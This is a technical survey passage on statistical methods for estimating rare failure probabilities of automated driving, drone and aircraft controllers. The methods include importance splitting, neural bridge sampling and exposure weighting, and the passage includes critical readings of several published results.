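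The algorithm keeps a work-list for each run, which stores the values of each part of the formula, so that it doesn't have to evaluate every prefix from scratch. In a run of 40 steps, the 40 prefixes contain 820 steps in total. When a new state arrives, the algorithm updates the simple conditions first and then the parts built from them. For the grace period, it keeps a running maximum of $c$ over the last three seconds. When a run is split, each copy starts with the work-list up to that point.

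In this kind of test, evaluating the formula may take little computing time compared with running the controller, which solves an optimisation problem at every step. Deshmukh and colleagues, who devised the work-lists, measured an overhead of less than 1% on large industrial models. In most experiments, they saved 10% to 20% of the simulation time by stopping a run as soon as its verdict was certain.

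The saved state must also include the work-list. If a copy lost the record of a cut-in two seconds earlier, the grace period would end too soon and the copy would break a rule that the original run had obeyed. Jegourel and colleagues make the same point about the timers in a formula. A later paper, *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (Jegourel, Legay and colleagues, 2015), restricts which operators can be nested, because otherwise the memory this requires can grow with the length of the time windows.

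### Why a copy stays below the level

Copying a run partway through is valid for the reasons given in the previous section, provided that a run below a level can't climb back above it. The safe-distance rule meets this condition. The value $r_i$ depends only on the present and the past, so later events can't change it. If $\rho_t$ is the robustness of the run up to step $t$, then

$$\rho_{t+1} = \min(\rho_t,\, r_{t+1}) \le \rho_t.$$

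A copy that starts below the level therefore ends below it, whatever sensor errors follow. The same argument holds for every rule that requires conditions on the present and past to always hold.

It fails for many rules with "eventually". Suppose a rule requires the car to regain the safe distance at some moment within three seconds after a cut-in. The robustness is then the largest margin reached in those three seconds, so it can rise as the run continues. Take 1,000 runs that all begin with a cut-in that leaves the gap six metres too short and differ only in what happens afterwards. In 100 of them the margin never reaches one metre, and in 50 of those the car never regains the safe distance, so the failure probability is 5%.

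With levels at one metre and zero, the tester keeps the 100 runs and makes 900 copies. But every run was already below one metre at the cut-in, so the copies all restart there, and only 5% of them fail. The next stage has 95 failures in 1,000 runs, 50 among the kept runs and 45 among the copies. The estimate is $0.1 \times 0.095$, or 0.95%, about a fifth of the true value.

In 2013, Jegourel and colleagues required that a run's score never move away from the rare event as the run continues. They warned that levels made by relaxing the deadline of an "eventually" property conflict with this requirement.

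A bound on the final score can restore the condition. Deshmukh and colleagues compute an interval that contains every robustness value still possible for an unfinished run. Outcomes are ruled out as the run continues, so the upper end of the interval never rises. A tester could copy a run when the upper end drops below the level. For the "eventually" rule, however, the upper end stays high until the three seconds are over, because the car might still open a large gap. Copies made after that all share the same final verdict, so splitting has no advantage over naive Monte Carlo.

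The four rules that Innes and Ramamoorthy tested all avoid this problem. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) notes that formal traffic rules often use "always", whereas descriptions of dangerous situations mostly need "eventually" and "until". But one motorway rule forbids a car from moving into the right-hand lane when a vehicle ahead on the access ramp is about to join the motorway, and Maierhofer and colleagues express "about to" with "eventually".

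### The lane change under four rules

The test uses the four-second lane change described at the start. The lidar detector is PointPillars, a neural network that finds objects in laser scans. Innes and Ramamoorthy replace it with two Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict a quantity and its uncertainty. One predicts whether the detector misses a vehicle, and the other predicts the error in the vehicle's detected position and orientation. They trained both on 65,500 detections from nuScenes. The estimates are valid only to the extent that this error model matches the real sensor.

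The controller uses model-predictive control. At each step it takes new observations and plans several steps ahead, weighing eight goals such as reaching 30 metres per second and staying near the centre of a lane.

The rules require the car to:

- keep the safe distance,
- avoid unnecessary hard braking,
- avoid driving so slowly that it impedes traffic,
- avoid driving faster than the traffic to its left, with exceptions for slow traffic and access ramps.

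Innes and Ramamoorthy attribute all four to the Vienna Convention, but Maierhofer and colleagues cite the Convention only for the first two and base the others on German law.

The results also depend on the parameters in the rules. With the values given above, the safe distance to a stationary obstacle is 26 metres at 20 metres per second. The obstacle in the test is at most 25 metres ahead, so the car would break the first rule in every run. Innes and Ramamoorthy must have used other values or applied the rule only to moving cars.

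They started splitting with $N = 250$ runs, discarded $K = 25$ per stage and compared the results with three baselines. The first was naive Monte Carlo with 250 runs. The second was importance sampling from a fixed distribution in which the detector misses half of all vehicles. The third was importance sampling from a neural network that learned over ten rounds of 250 runs, using the cross-entropy method. The reference comes from 100,000 naive runs. The table gives means, with the published spread for splitting and for the one non-zero naive result:

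| Rule | Reference | Splitting | Naive, 250 runs | Fixed importance sampling | Learned importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance | $9.1 \times 10^{-3}$ | $(8.8 \pm 6.2) \times 10^{-3}$ | $(12 \pm 4.0) \times 10^{-3}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | $7.1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Unnecessary braking | $2.0 \times 10^{-3}$ | $(1.5 \pm 2.1) \times 10^{-3}$ | 0 | $2.8 \times 10^{-8}$ | $7.6 \times 10^{-22}$ |
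| Traffic flow | $3.6 \times 10^{-3}$ | $(4.7 \pm 3.4) \times 10^{-3}$ | 0 | $2.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | $4.4 \times 10^{-18}$ |
| Faster than left traffic | $4.8 \times 10^{-5}$ | $(3.5 \pm 18) \times 10^{-4}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fixed sampler has the problem of widely varying likelihood ratios described earlier. Its detector misses half of all vehicles, so runs with only a few misses almost never occur, even though they should contribute most to the average.

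The learned sampler is more misleading. For the traffic-flow rule, it appeared to improve because it produced more failures as training went on, but its estimate of their probability fell. Innes and Ramamoorthy conclude that it learned to produce a small set of very unlikely failures. A tester could detect this problem without a reference value by checking whether the average weight of all runs, including safe ones, is close to 1. For the rarest rule, the sampler's scores stopped falling after about six rounds, and it found no failures.

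### How good the splitting estimates are

Splitting clearly beats both importance samplers. For the first three rules, its mean is within about 30% of the reference. Its advantage over naive Monte Carlo is much less certain, because splitting used more runs.

Each stage keeps 90% of the runs, and $0.9^{94}$ is about $5 \times 10^{-5}$, so reaching the reference value for the rarest rule takes about 94 stages. With 25 new runs per stage, that makes 2,350 partial runs on top of the first 250, about ten times the naive baseline's budget. The same calculation for the other rules gives the following comparison, where the last column is the standard deviation of naive Monte Carlo with as many runs as splitting:

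| Rule | Stages | Runs, including partial ones | Published spread of splitting | Naive, same number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance | 45 | 1,400 | $6.2 \times 10^{-3}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Unnecessary braking | 59 | 1,700 | $2.1 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Traffic flow | 53 | 1,600 | $3.4 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Faster than left traffic | 94 | 2,600 | $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$ | $0.14 \times 10^{-3}$ |

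If the published spreads are standard deviations, naive Monte Carlo would have been more precise than splitting for every rule. This holds even if each partial run, being shorter, counts as half a full run. The naive baseline also happened to record no violations of the traffic-flow rule in its five repetitions of 250 runs. The expected number was 4.5, and the chance of seeing none was about 1%.

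The first three probabilities are high enough that splitting could not have helped much, as the earlier table showed. The published spread for the safe-distance rule is also 70% of the estimate, whereas 45 stages of 250 independent runs would give a relative error of about 14%. This suggests that the 250 runs in each stage gave only about as much precision as ten independent runs would, though the spread is itself uncertain because it comes from five repetitions.

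For the rule violated least often, the splitting estimate is seven times the reference. The reference is imprecise because it rests on about five failures in 100,000 runs (the published value implies 4.8). That count is compatible with a true probability between about $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ and $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$, and the splitting estimate is three times the upper end of that range.

The published standard deviation for this rule can't be right either. The standard deviation of five nonnegative values is largest when four of them are zero, which makes it $\sqrt{5}$ times the mean. Here that is $7.8 \times 10^{-4}$, less than half the published $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$. Either the published figure or the number of repetitions is a misprint. In both cases, the result shows that splitting reached failures that the baselines missed, but it doesn't provide a usable probability.

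Innes and Ramamoorthy state in their abstract that splitting gives better estimates in fewer simulations. Later in the paper they acknowledge that the adaptive number of runs complicates such comparisons, and plan to repeat them with equal computing effort.

### Extinctions and the discard rate

The results also depended on $K$, which Innes and Ramamoorthy varied from 2 to 225 out of 250. For the rarest rule, both low and high values led to an unacceptable number of extinctions, stages at which all runs have the same robustness. Any level that discards one run then discards them all, so the algorithm has nothing to copy.

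Splitting produces exact ties in robustness, which would be rare in an ordinary continuous measurement. Each copy inherits the lowest value reached before the split. If the gap only widens afterward, all copies with the same history keep that value as their final robustness. Conditions that take only the values 1 and −1 produce more ties.

The time step makes this worse. The lane change has 40 steps, and splitting needs about 94 levels for the rarest rule, so runs often pass several levels in one step. Copies for successive levels then start from the same state.

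With $K = 225$, only 25 runs survive each stage, and they can easily descend from one or two ancestors. The reason low values also fail is less obvious, since discarding one run at a time is best in the ideal theory. With $K = 2$, the algorithm needs about 1,240 stages, which may give tied copies more chances to replace the other runs.

Ties can also distort an estimate without ending the test. Suppose 125 of the 250 runs share the highest score. The algorithm has to discard all 125, even though $K$ is 25, so the correct factor for that stage is 0.5. A program that still multiplied by 0.9 would inflate the estimate by a factor of 1.8. The published formula avoids this error by using the number of runs actually discarded.

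Fixed levels can cause the other kind of extinction, in which no run reaches the next level. In 2015, Jegourel and colleagues tried evenly spaced levels on one model, with 500 runs per level. No runs succeeded until the last two levels were about five points apart on a scale of 99.

### Robustness or time-to-collision

Minimum time-to-collision is a kind of robustness. For the rule "always keep the time-to-collision above 0.1 seconds", the robustness is the minimum time-to-collision minus 0.1 seconds. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* notes that its formulas would also work with time-to-collision in place of a safe distance. The choice is therefore which quantity to put into the formula.

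Time-to-collision and safe-distance robustness can give different pictures of the same situation. If one car follows another five metres behind, both at 30 metres per second, the time-to-collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing. But the safe distance is 11.1 metres, so the robustness is −6.1. The robustness falls as the following car gets closer, so it can guide splitting well before a collision is imminent.

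But breaking the safe-distance rule is a much milder event than a crash. When Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 recorded vehicles on German motorways, only 63% kept the safe distance and 37% obeyed all the rules tested. A failure probability for this rule measures how likely a vehicle is to break it, so a developer who wants the probability of a crash has to make the crash the final level.

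Jegourel and colleagues explained in 2015 that the ideal score would rank unfinished runs by how likely they are to end in failure. Neither distance nor time does this exactly. For example, a gap of 22 metres is more dangerous if the tracker has just lost the car ahead, but neither score depends on the tracker.

Lin and colleagues come closer to the ideal. They generate many feasible paths for the car from the current traffic situation and measure how often a condition stays as it is now, true or false, over the next moments. They scale this share to a number between −1 and 1 and train a Gaussian process to predict it quickly. They built the method for planning and monitoring, and they sample paths evenly rather than from a particular policy. Using it for splitting would require sampling paths from the policy itself, which takes extra simulations. With fixed levels, a poor score makes the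 estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, so the prediction is useful if it saves more simulation runs than it needs.

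## Reinforcement-learning agents, drones and aircraft

In the lane change that Innes and Ramamoorthy tested, a neural network only detects the other vehicles, and an optimiser chooses how to steer and brake. In other systems, a network chooses the actions itself, and developers often train it by reinforcement learning.

### What a neural controller changes

Engineers can often work out from a classical controller's equations how it will behave near its limits. A neural network's equations are of little help because they contain thousands or millions of weights. Splitting doesn't need them, because it treats the policy as a black box. Some faster methods need the gradient of the score, which shows how to change the conditions to make a run more dangerous. For these methods, the simulator can be a bigger obstacle than the network, because standard networks have gradients almost everywhere,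 while a simulator that renders camera images may not provide any.

A neural controller can also change its action abruptly between nearby states. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) examines networks for aircraft collision avoidance, loosely inspired by ACAS X. Such a network picks one action from a short list, so it can choose "climb" in one encounter and "descend" in a nearly identical one. In splitting over scenario settings, a slight change to $X$ may change an action early in the run and turn a near-collision into a wide miss, which the tester then has to reject. This is less of a problem in trajectory splitting, because each copy keeps the actions taken before the split.

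| Feature of the controller | Splitting over scenario settings | Trajectory splitting |
|---|---|---|
| No usable equations | Works | Works |
| Abrupt changes of action | Works, but the tester may reject most moves | Works, but a run may fall through several levels in one step |
| Recurrent memory | Each run rebuilds it from the beginning | The saved state has to include it |
| Randomly sampled actions | The random draws have to be part of $X$ | New draws make the copies diverge |
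| No randomness after the start, in the controller or the world | Works | No gain over naive Monte Carlo |

Randomly sampled actions come from training, where agents try different actions to explore. To split such a policy over settings, the tester can write each action as a function of a random number $u$ between 0 and 1. An agent that brakes with probability 0.3 then brakes whenever $u < 0.3$. This makes the run reproducible, but changing $u$ from 0.31 to 0.29 still flips the action. Many developers switch the sampling off before deployment, and the tester should then do the same, because a policy with exploration noise has a different failure probability.

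Katz and colleagues don't sample runs at all. They divide the state space into cells and use a verification tool to find the set $A_c$ of all actions that the network could choose somewhere in cell $c$. With $T(c' \mid c, a)$ as the chance of moving to cell $c'$ after action $a$, they compute

$$\Pr(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_{c'} T(c' \mid c, a)\,\Pr(c'),$$

starting from a probability of 1 in the unsafe cells. If climbing leads to a collision with a probability of 0.02 and descending with 0.3, a cell that contains both actions gets 0.3, even if the network chooses to descend in only 1% of it. The tool therefore divides cells further near the borders. The result is an upper bound, which splitting can't provide. But the method needs the network's weights and a model of the aircraft's motion with finitely many outcomes per action, and the number of cells grows quickly with the number of inputs.

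### Using the failures of weaker agents

A learned controller often fails early in training. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) use those failures to test the final agent. They train a second network to predict the probability $h(x)$ that an agent fails from starting conditions $x$. They train it on runs the developer has already recorded, each with its starting conditions, outcome, stage of training and amount of exploration noise.

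To find a failure, they draw many starting conditions, run the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat. To estimate the failure probability, they use importance sampling. They draw starting conditions with a density proportional to $\pi_0(x)\sqrt{h(x)}$ and compute

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\text{run } i \text{ fails}\}\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{h(x_i)}}, \qquad m = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\sqrt{h(X)}\big].$$

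The square root appears because the starting conditions don't fully determine the outcome. Suppose an agent always fails from start A and fails once in 100 runs from an equally common start B. The best test then starts from A ten times as often as from B, rather than 100 times, because the outcome from B is uncertain and takes more runs to measure.

Uesato and colleagues tested two learned controllers, one that drives a simulated racing car on random tracks and fails when it hits a wall, and one that keeps a simulated humanoid standing. Random testing took a median of 1,000 runs to find a failure of the driving agent and 110,000 to find one of the humanoid. With the predictor, the medians were 5 and 33 runs, and the median gains in finding a failure were 198-fold and 3,100-fold. They also report that reliable estimation for the humanoid had previously taken more computation than training,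 and that the predictor reduced it to a practical amount. This is plausible because the humanoid trained for 300,000 runs, and random testing needs about 330,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one failure.

The approach assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to those of the earlier ones. The predictor can be wrong about how often failures happen, as long as it ranks the starting conditions correctly, because multiplying $h$ by a constant does not change the estimate. The approach can fail when training removes the old faults and adds a new one. Suppose $m$ is 0.01 and $\sqrt{h(x)}$ is only 0.001 where the new fault appears. The test then draws those conditions a tenth as often as naive Monte Carlo would and counts each failure ten times. If the new fault has a probability of $10^{-5}$, about 90% of tests with 100,000 runs will miss it and give an estimate that is too low.

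### Neural bridge sampling

Splitting moves from common to rare events by lowering a level, which needs no earlier agents. In 2020, Sinha, O’Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, kept this sequence of stages but replaced each hard level with a gradual penalty. At stage $k$, a run has the weight

$$w_k(x) = \exp\big(-\beta_k \max(0,\, f(x) - \gamma)\big).$$

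Failing runs have a weight of 1, and safer runs have less. With a threshold of 0.1 seconds and $\beta_k = 4$, a run with a minimum time-to-collision of 0.6 seconds has a weight of 0.14, and one with 1.1 seconds has 0.02. The runs at stage $k$ follow the distribution $P_k$, whose unnormalised density is $\rho_k(x) = \pi_0(x)\,w_k(x)$. The normalising constant $Z_k$ is the average weight of an ordinary run. It is 1 when $\beta_k = 0$ and approaches the failure probability as $\beta_k$ grows, so

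$$p = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{Z_k}{Z_{k-1}}\right) P_K\big(f(X) \le \gamma\big).$$

The ratios take the place of the fractions in splitting. The method works as follows:

1. Draw $N$ runs from $P_0$ and set $\beta_0 = 0$.
2. Raise $\beta$ until the extra penalty would reduce the average weight of the current runs to a chosen value, such as 0.1. In the final stage a smaller step may be enough.
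3. Resample the runs in proportion to their new weights, so that dangerous ones get more copies.
4. Vary each copy with several steps of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses gradients.
5. Train a normalizing flow to map the new runs to a standard normal distribution.
6. Estimate $Z_k/Z_{k-1}$ from the runs of both stages, and return to step 2 until a set share of the runs fail.
7. Multiply the ratios by the share of runs that fail.

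Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats $X$ as a ball on a landscape where probable and dangerous conditions are at low points. The tester gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a while, and accepts or rejects its final position. The slope includes the gradient of the safety score, multiplied by $\beta_k$, so the moves tend towards failure. A hard level gives no such slope, because a run just above it counts the same as one far above it.

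Pushing every run downhill without the rest of this procedure would invalidate the estimate. Sinha and colleagues give an example with two independent standard normal variables and a failure region where $|x_1| \ge 3$ and $x_2 \ge 3$. Plain gradient descent on their score gathers all the samples on the two lines $x_2 = |x_1|$, which have probability zero under $P_0$. Correcting for this distortion would require second derivatives, which usually take too much computation. Hamiltonian motion preserves volume, so it needs no such correction.

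Step 6 uses bridge sampling, which compares both distributions with an intermediate one:

$$\frac{Z_k}{Z_{k-1}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{P_{k-1}}\big[\sqrt{\rho_k(X)/\rho_{k-1}(X)}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{P_k}\big[\sqrt{\rho_{k-1}(X)/\rho_k(X)}\big]}.$$

The error depends on how much the two distributions overlap. If both are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and their means are 3 apart, 1,000 runs from each give a relative error of about 13%. Warping increases the overlap by using flows to map both sets of runs to nearly the same normal distribution. The estimate corrects for the stretching, so the ratio stays the same. If the means are then 0.5 apart, the error falls to about 1%.

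A test with $N$ runs per stage, $K$ stages and $T$ moves per copy takes $N(1 + KT) + 2KN$ simulator queries. With 1,000 runs, five stages and ten moves, the total is 61,000 queries, including 10,000 for the warps. Sinha and colleagues count a query that returns both the score and its gradient as one, although computing a gradient usually takes extra time. Their error formula assumes many runs and well-mixed chains, so the method can miss a kind of failure that its chains never reach.

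### Tests on three learned controllers and two rockets

Sinha and colleagues compared neural bridge sampling with naive Monte Carlo, AMS, and a version of their own method without warps. Each test used between 50,000 and 100,000 simulator queries. All of the tests varied scenario settings and ran every simulation from the beginning. The errors below are square roots of the published mean squared errors over ten trials:

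| Task | Controller | Failure probability | Naive | AMS | Without warps | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Neural network | $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | Classical | $2.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | Classical | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| AttentionAgentRacer | Neural networks | about $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
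| WorldModelRacer | Neural networks | about $9.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

The reference probabilities come from 50 million naive runs for MountainCar and the rockets, but from only two million for the racers. The racers' runs produced about 50 failures of the first racer and 19 of the second, so their reference probabilities have relative errors of about 14% and 23%. The estimation errors given for the racers therefore include only the spread of the estimates, not their bias.

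In MountainCar, a standard reinforcement-learning task, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Other researchers had formally verified that a neural network controller for this task earns a reward above 90 from every starting position in a given range, provided that the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the same controller fell short of that reward about once in 62,500 runs. These failures don't contradict the proof, because it covers only starts at zero speed, which form a line in the two-dimensional space of positions and speeds.

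AMS probably did about as well as naive Monte Carlo here, which is a poor result for a problem with two variables. It appears to do worse because the naive result was lucky. With 100,000 runs, naive Monte Carlo has an expected error of 79% at this probability, but its error here was 49%. Sinha and colleagues instead attribute the apparent gap to the irregular shape of the failure region, in which MCMC moves poorly.

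The rockets have to land within 15 metres of the centre of a pad, and 100 random parameters set the wind gusts during the flight. A stronger engine makes landing safer but leaves less capacity for payload, so the engineers want to know whether a design fails less than once in 100,000 landings. Neither of the two designs meets this limit. At this budget, naive Monte Carlo would find only one or two failures of the first rocket on average, too few to tell whether it meets the limit. Neural bridge sampling puts the first rocket's failure rate clearly above the limit, and AMS, with an error of 18%, could probably have shown this too.

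The racing agents drive from camera-like images on random tracks described by 24 settings. One simulation takes up to a minute. AttentionAgentRacer earns a reward of 150 or less about 2.6 times as often as WorldModelRacer, even though its average reward is slightly higher, at 903 against 899. A developer who looked only at averages would therefore prefer the agent that fails more often. AttentionAgentRacer's failures fall into two groups, while WorldModelRacer's form one. Both agents struggle on tracks where consecutive checkpoints differ sharply in angle and distance from the centre.

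Sinha and colleagues say that their method clearly shows WorldModelRacer to be safer at these extremes. One test of each agent would not be enough to show this, since the difference between the agents is only about 1.2 times its standard error. Averaging ten tests raises that ratio to about four but takes half a million to a million simulations per agent. The two million naive runs per agent distinguish the agents almost as well, so the method cuts the number of simulations by a factor of two to four here, much less than on the rockets.

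Because the racing simulator provides no gradients, Sinha and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to the scores and used its gradients instead. An inaccurate gradient makes the moves less efficient, but it doesn't distort the distribution if the tester still accepts or rejects each move using the simulator's own score. Most of the improvement over AMS on the racers came from the warps. Gradients alone barely improved on AMS there and did worse than AMS on the second rocket.

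AMS cut the variance by factors of about 34 and 6 on the two classically controlled rockets, but had almost no advantage on any of the three learned controllers. The number of settings can't explain the difference, because the rockets have the most. Abrupt changes in a network's actions may be responsible, but the tasks differ in many other ways, and Sinha and colleagues did not test any task with both kinds of controller.

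### Collision risk between aircraft

Aircraft studies used trajectory splitting long before the driving studies did. In free flight, a proposed way of organising air traffic, crews choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Bakker et al. (2006) used the interacting particle system to estimate collision risk under these rules, because their model had too many interacting variables for exact calculation or counting collisions in naive runs to be practical. They demonstrated the method on a scenario with eight aircraft. The simulations model crews and equipment with rules and include no neural controller.

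In the first scenarios the group studied, most of the collision probability came from diffusion, small random disturbances that add up over time. Copying runs partway through works well for this kind of randomness. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis for Large Scale Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Blom, Bakker and Krystul, 2007) extended the approach to larger systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes. *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* later applied it to two cars.

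Sudden equipment failures are harder to handle, for the same reason as the lidar blackout described earlier. Suppose the navigation signal fails in one flight in 100,000, and losing it raises the chance of a collision from $10^{-8}$ to 0.01. Flights without a signal then account for about 91% of the total collision probability of $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$, but most tests with 1,000 particles would include no such flights and give an estimate 11 times too low. The tester can avoid this by running separate tests with and without the signal and weighting each result by how often that condition occurs. Researchers have combined the interacting particle system with this kind of decomposition for simulated drones and air taxis over an urban area south of Paris.

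Mishra, Maskell and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation*, split over the starting state instead. Their method is meant to let a drone compute the risk of conflict during flight, as part of a system for avoiding other aircraft. The drone measures an intruding aircraft's position twice a second, and a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, estimates that aircraft's position, speed and acceleration. The algorithm draws possible states from this estimate and projects each one 20 seconds ahead. A conflict occurs if the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other. The simulation treats both aircraft as moving points that take no evasive action, so it doesn't test any controller, learned or classical.

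Mishra and colleagues point out that interacting particles would have no advantage over naive Monte Carlo here, because each path is deterministic once the algorithm has drawn the intruder's state. They use 100 samples per stage, keep ten, and allow at most seven stages, so the smallest probability they can report is $10^{-8}$. In a head-on pass with the flight paths 1,000 metres apart, one estimate took five stages and came to $5.2 \times 10^{-5}$. If this estimate is right, naive Monte Carlo with the same 500 samples would have only about a 3% chance of finding a conflict.

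They estimated a probability of about $10^{-2}$ and reported a relative error of 4% for subset simulation with 10,000 samples, compared with 48% for naive Monte Carlo with the same number. Naive Monte Carlo needed a million samples to reach similar accuracy. These figures are inconsistent, because naive Monte Carlo with 10,000 samples has a relative error of about 10% at a probability of $10^{-2}$. An error of 48% implies a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-4}$, and an error of 4% with a million samples implies about $6 \times 10^{-4}$. The true probability may therefore have been about 20 times lower than the subset-simulation estimate, though the figures may also have been misread or misreported.

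An introductory example in the same work gives another reason for doubt. It estimates the probability that a two-dimensional standard normal variable lands in a circle of radius 1 centred at $(3, -3)$. The true value is about $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$. Naive Monte Carlo with 100,000 samples gave $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$, while subset simulation gave 0.02, about 80 times too high. The printed rule for accepting a move compares only how close the old and new points are to the circle and omits their likelihood under the base distribution, so the samples drift towards the circle.

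The rule for aircraft includes the base distribution but still favours paths that pass closer to the drone. If how strongly it favours them depends on the current level, as the pseudocode suggests, it can inflate the fraction at each stage by a factor of up to 1.65. Over the roughly three stages needed here, that is too little to explain a factor of 20. Still, as in the cut-in study from Zenseact, this kind of error could be present even if repeated tests agreed closely.

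### Quadrotors and learned flight control

Few if any studies from 2024 to 2026 seem to apply splitting to quadrotors (drones with four rotors) or to learned flight control. The closest recent work uses importance sampling on a classical controller. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) simulate a quadrotor with a PD controller, the same type that steers the cars in the two-car lane change. The quadrotor starts from a random 12-component state. It must be above 0.92 metres within one second and stay there, and it must never exceed 1.5 metres during the five-second flight.

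Dietrich and colleagues train a Gaussian process to find a region of starting states likely to lead to failure, then draw 15% of the runs from that region and the rest from the base distribution. This mixture caps every likelihood ratio at $1/0.85$, or about 1.18. The learned region missed some of the failures, but the runs from the base distribution still cover those, so the final bound remains valid however poor the Gaussian process is. Splitting has no comparable protection when its surviving runs miss a kind of failure.

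With a million runs, the method gives an upper limit of 0.0138 on the failure probability at 99.9999% confidence. Counting failures in a million naive runs gives a limit of 0.0143, and 100 million naive runs put the true value at about 0.0137. Failures are common in this case, with about 13,700 expected in a million naive runs.

The method would be much less useful for a rare failure. Its bound includes a term that depends only on the number of runs, the confidence and the cap on the ratios. With the values above, this term is $4 \times 10^{-5}$, so even a perfect controller couldn't get a bound below that. A million naive runs without a failure would give a bound of $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$ at the same confidence. Certifying a failure rate of one in a million with the method would take at least 40 million runs.

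Trajectory splitting has also barely been tested on reinforcement-learning controllers. The driving studies that copied runs partway through used an optimiser or a PD controller. The software platform for the aircraft work takes part in the ARCH competition, but Abate and colleagues report results for it on only two benchmarks, a heated tank and a standard random process. Another tool in their report, hpnmg, automatically derives the score for splitting from a formula in signal temporal logic. However, it works on hybrid Petri nets, which describe a system as a network of states and timed or random transitions, and a large neural controller is hard to write in that form.

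The choice of test problems may be part of the reason. In MountainCar, only the starting position and speed are random, and in the racing task, only the track, which the simulator generates before the race begins. Copying either run partway through would therefore only repeat it. The rockets meet new gusts throughout the descent, so copies could diverge, but their controller is classical. A drone flown by a neural network through gusty wind would combine a learned policy with the ongoing randomness that trajectory splitting needs.

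## From a probability per run to a failure rate on the road

Splitting estimates the probability of failure per simulated run, for one kind of scene under one base distribution. Regulators and insurers use failure rates per mile or hour. To convert the probability into such a rate, the tester needs to know how often the scene occurs in real traffic and how well the base distribution describes it. Errors in the scene's frequency or in the base distribution can be much larger than the sampling error that splitting reduces.

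### Weighting scenarios by exposure

Suppose a car meets scenario $s$ on average $\lambda_s$ times per mile and fails with probability $p_s$ each time. Expected failures add up even if the encounters are not independent, so the failure rate per mile is

$$R = \sum_s \lambda_s\, p_s.$$

The frequency $\lambda_s$ is called the exposure. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes measuring it from recorded driving by tagging activities such as lane changes and braking, searching for the combination of tags that makes up the scenario, and counting the matches per hour.

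A mild scenario can matter more than a dangerous one (the figures are invented):

| Scenario | One encounter every | Failure probability per encounter | Failures per billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cut-in | 10 miles | 1 in 10 million | 10 |
| Blocked lane with traffic merging from both sides | 100,000 miles | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

A failure is 1,000 times more likely per encounter with the blocked lane than per cut-in, but the blocked lane causes a tenth as many failures overall. It can still cause more injuries if its failures are more severe. If 50% of the blocked-lane failures and 2% of the cut-in failures injure someone, the blocked lane causes 0.5 injuries per billion miles and the cut-ins cause 0.2.

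Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) use this kind of weighting in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* for BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road. The system works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. They treat brief encounters, such as a cut-in, separately from situations that last, such as following a truck. For situations that last, they multiply the share of driving time spent in each one by its failure rate per hour.

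Estimates of exposure also have sampling error. In one illustrative example, the car meets a partially blocked lane 0.02 times per hour. Recording 100 encounters, enough for a relative error of about 10%, would take 5,000 hours of driving. Estimates also depend on the type of data. According to *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024), the crash rate from SHRP 2, a study of everyday driving, is about ten times the rate of non-fatal crashes in crash records.

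The scenarios in the sum must not overlap, and $\lambda_s$ and $p_s$ must refer to the same set of encounters. Gyllenhammar and colleagues, for instance, sampled only the part of their traffic model that produced the most collisions, so multiplying their injury probabilities by the frequency of all cut-ins would give too high a rate. A scenario that nobody thought of contributes nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is, and Werling and colleagues know of no method for identifying hazards that can be called complete.

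### One failure in 1,250 miles

Norden and colleagues converted their OpenPilot failure probability, about one in 10,000 runs, directly into a rate per mile. Each run lasted ten seconds at about 20 metres per second, so it covered about 200 metres. Ten thousand runs therefore cover about 2,000 kilometres, which gives one failure in about 1,250 miles.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes a road that always looks like the simulated one:

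- The car is always on the same one-kilometre stretch of highway, with five other vehicles nearby.
- It is never night. The sun's height is uniformly distributed between 0 and 90 degrees.
- It rains in 42% of the runs, a share that follows from the assumed distribution of cloud cover. If two thirds of the failure probability came from those runs and it rained 10% of the time on real roads, the figure would become one in about 1,850 miles.
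- Each vehicle's starting speed is independent of its position, unlike in real traffic.
- Nobody is supervising. OpenPilot requires an attentive driver, and the simulation leaves out the system that disengages when the driver looks away.

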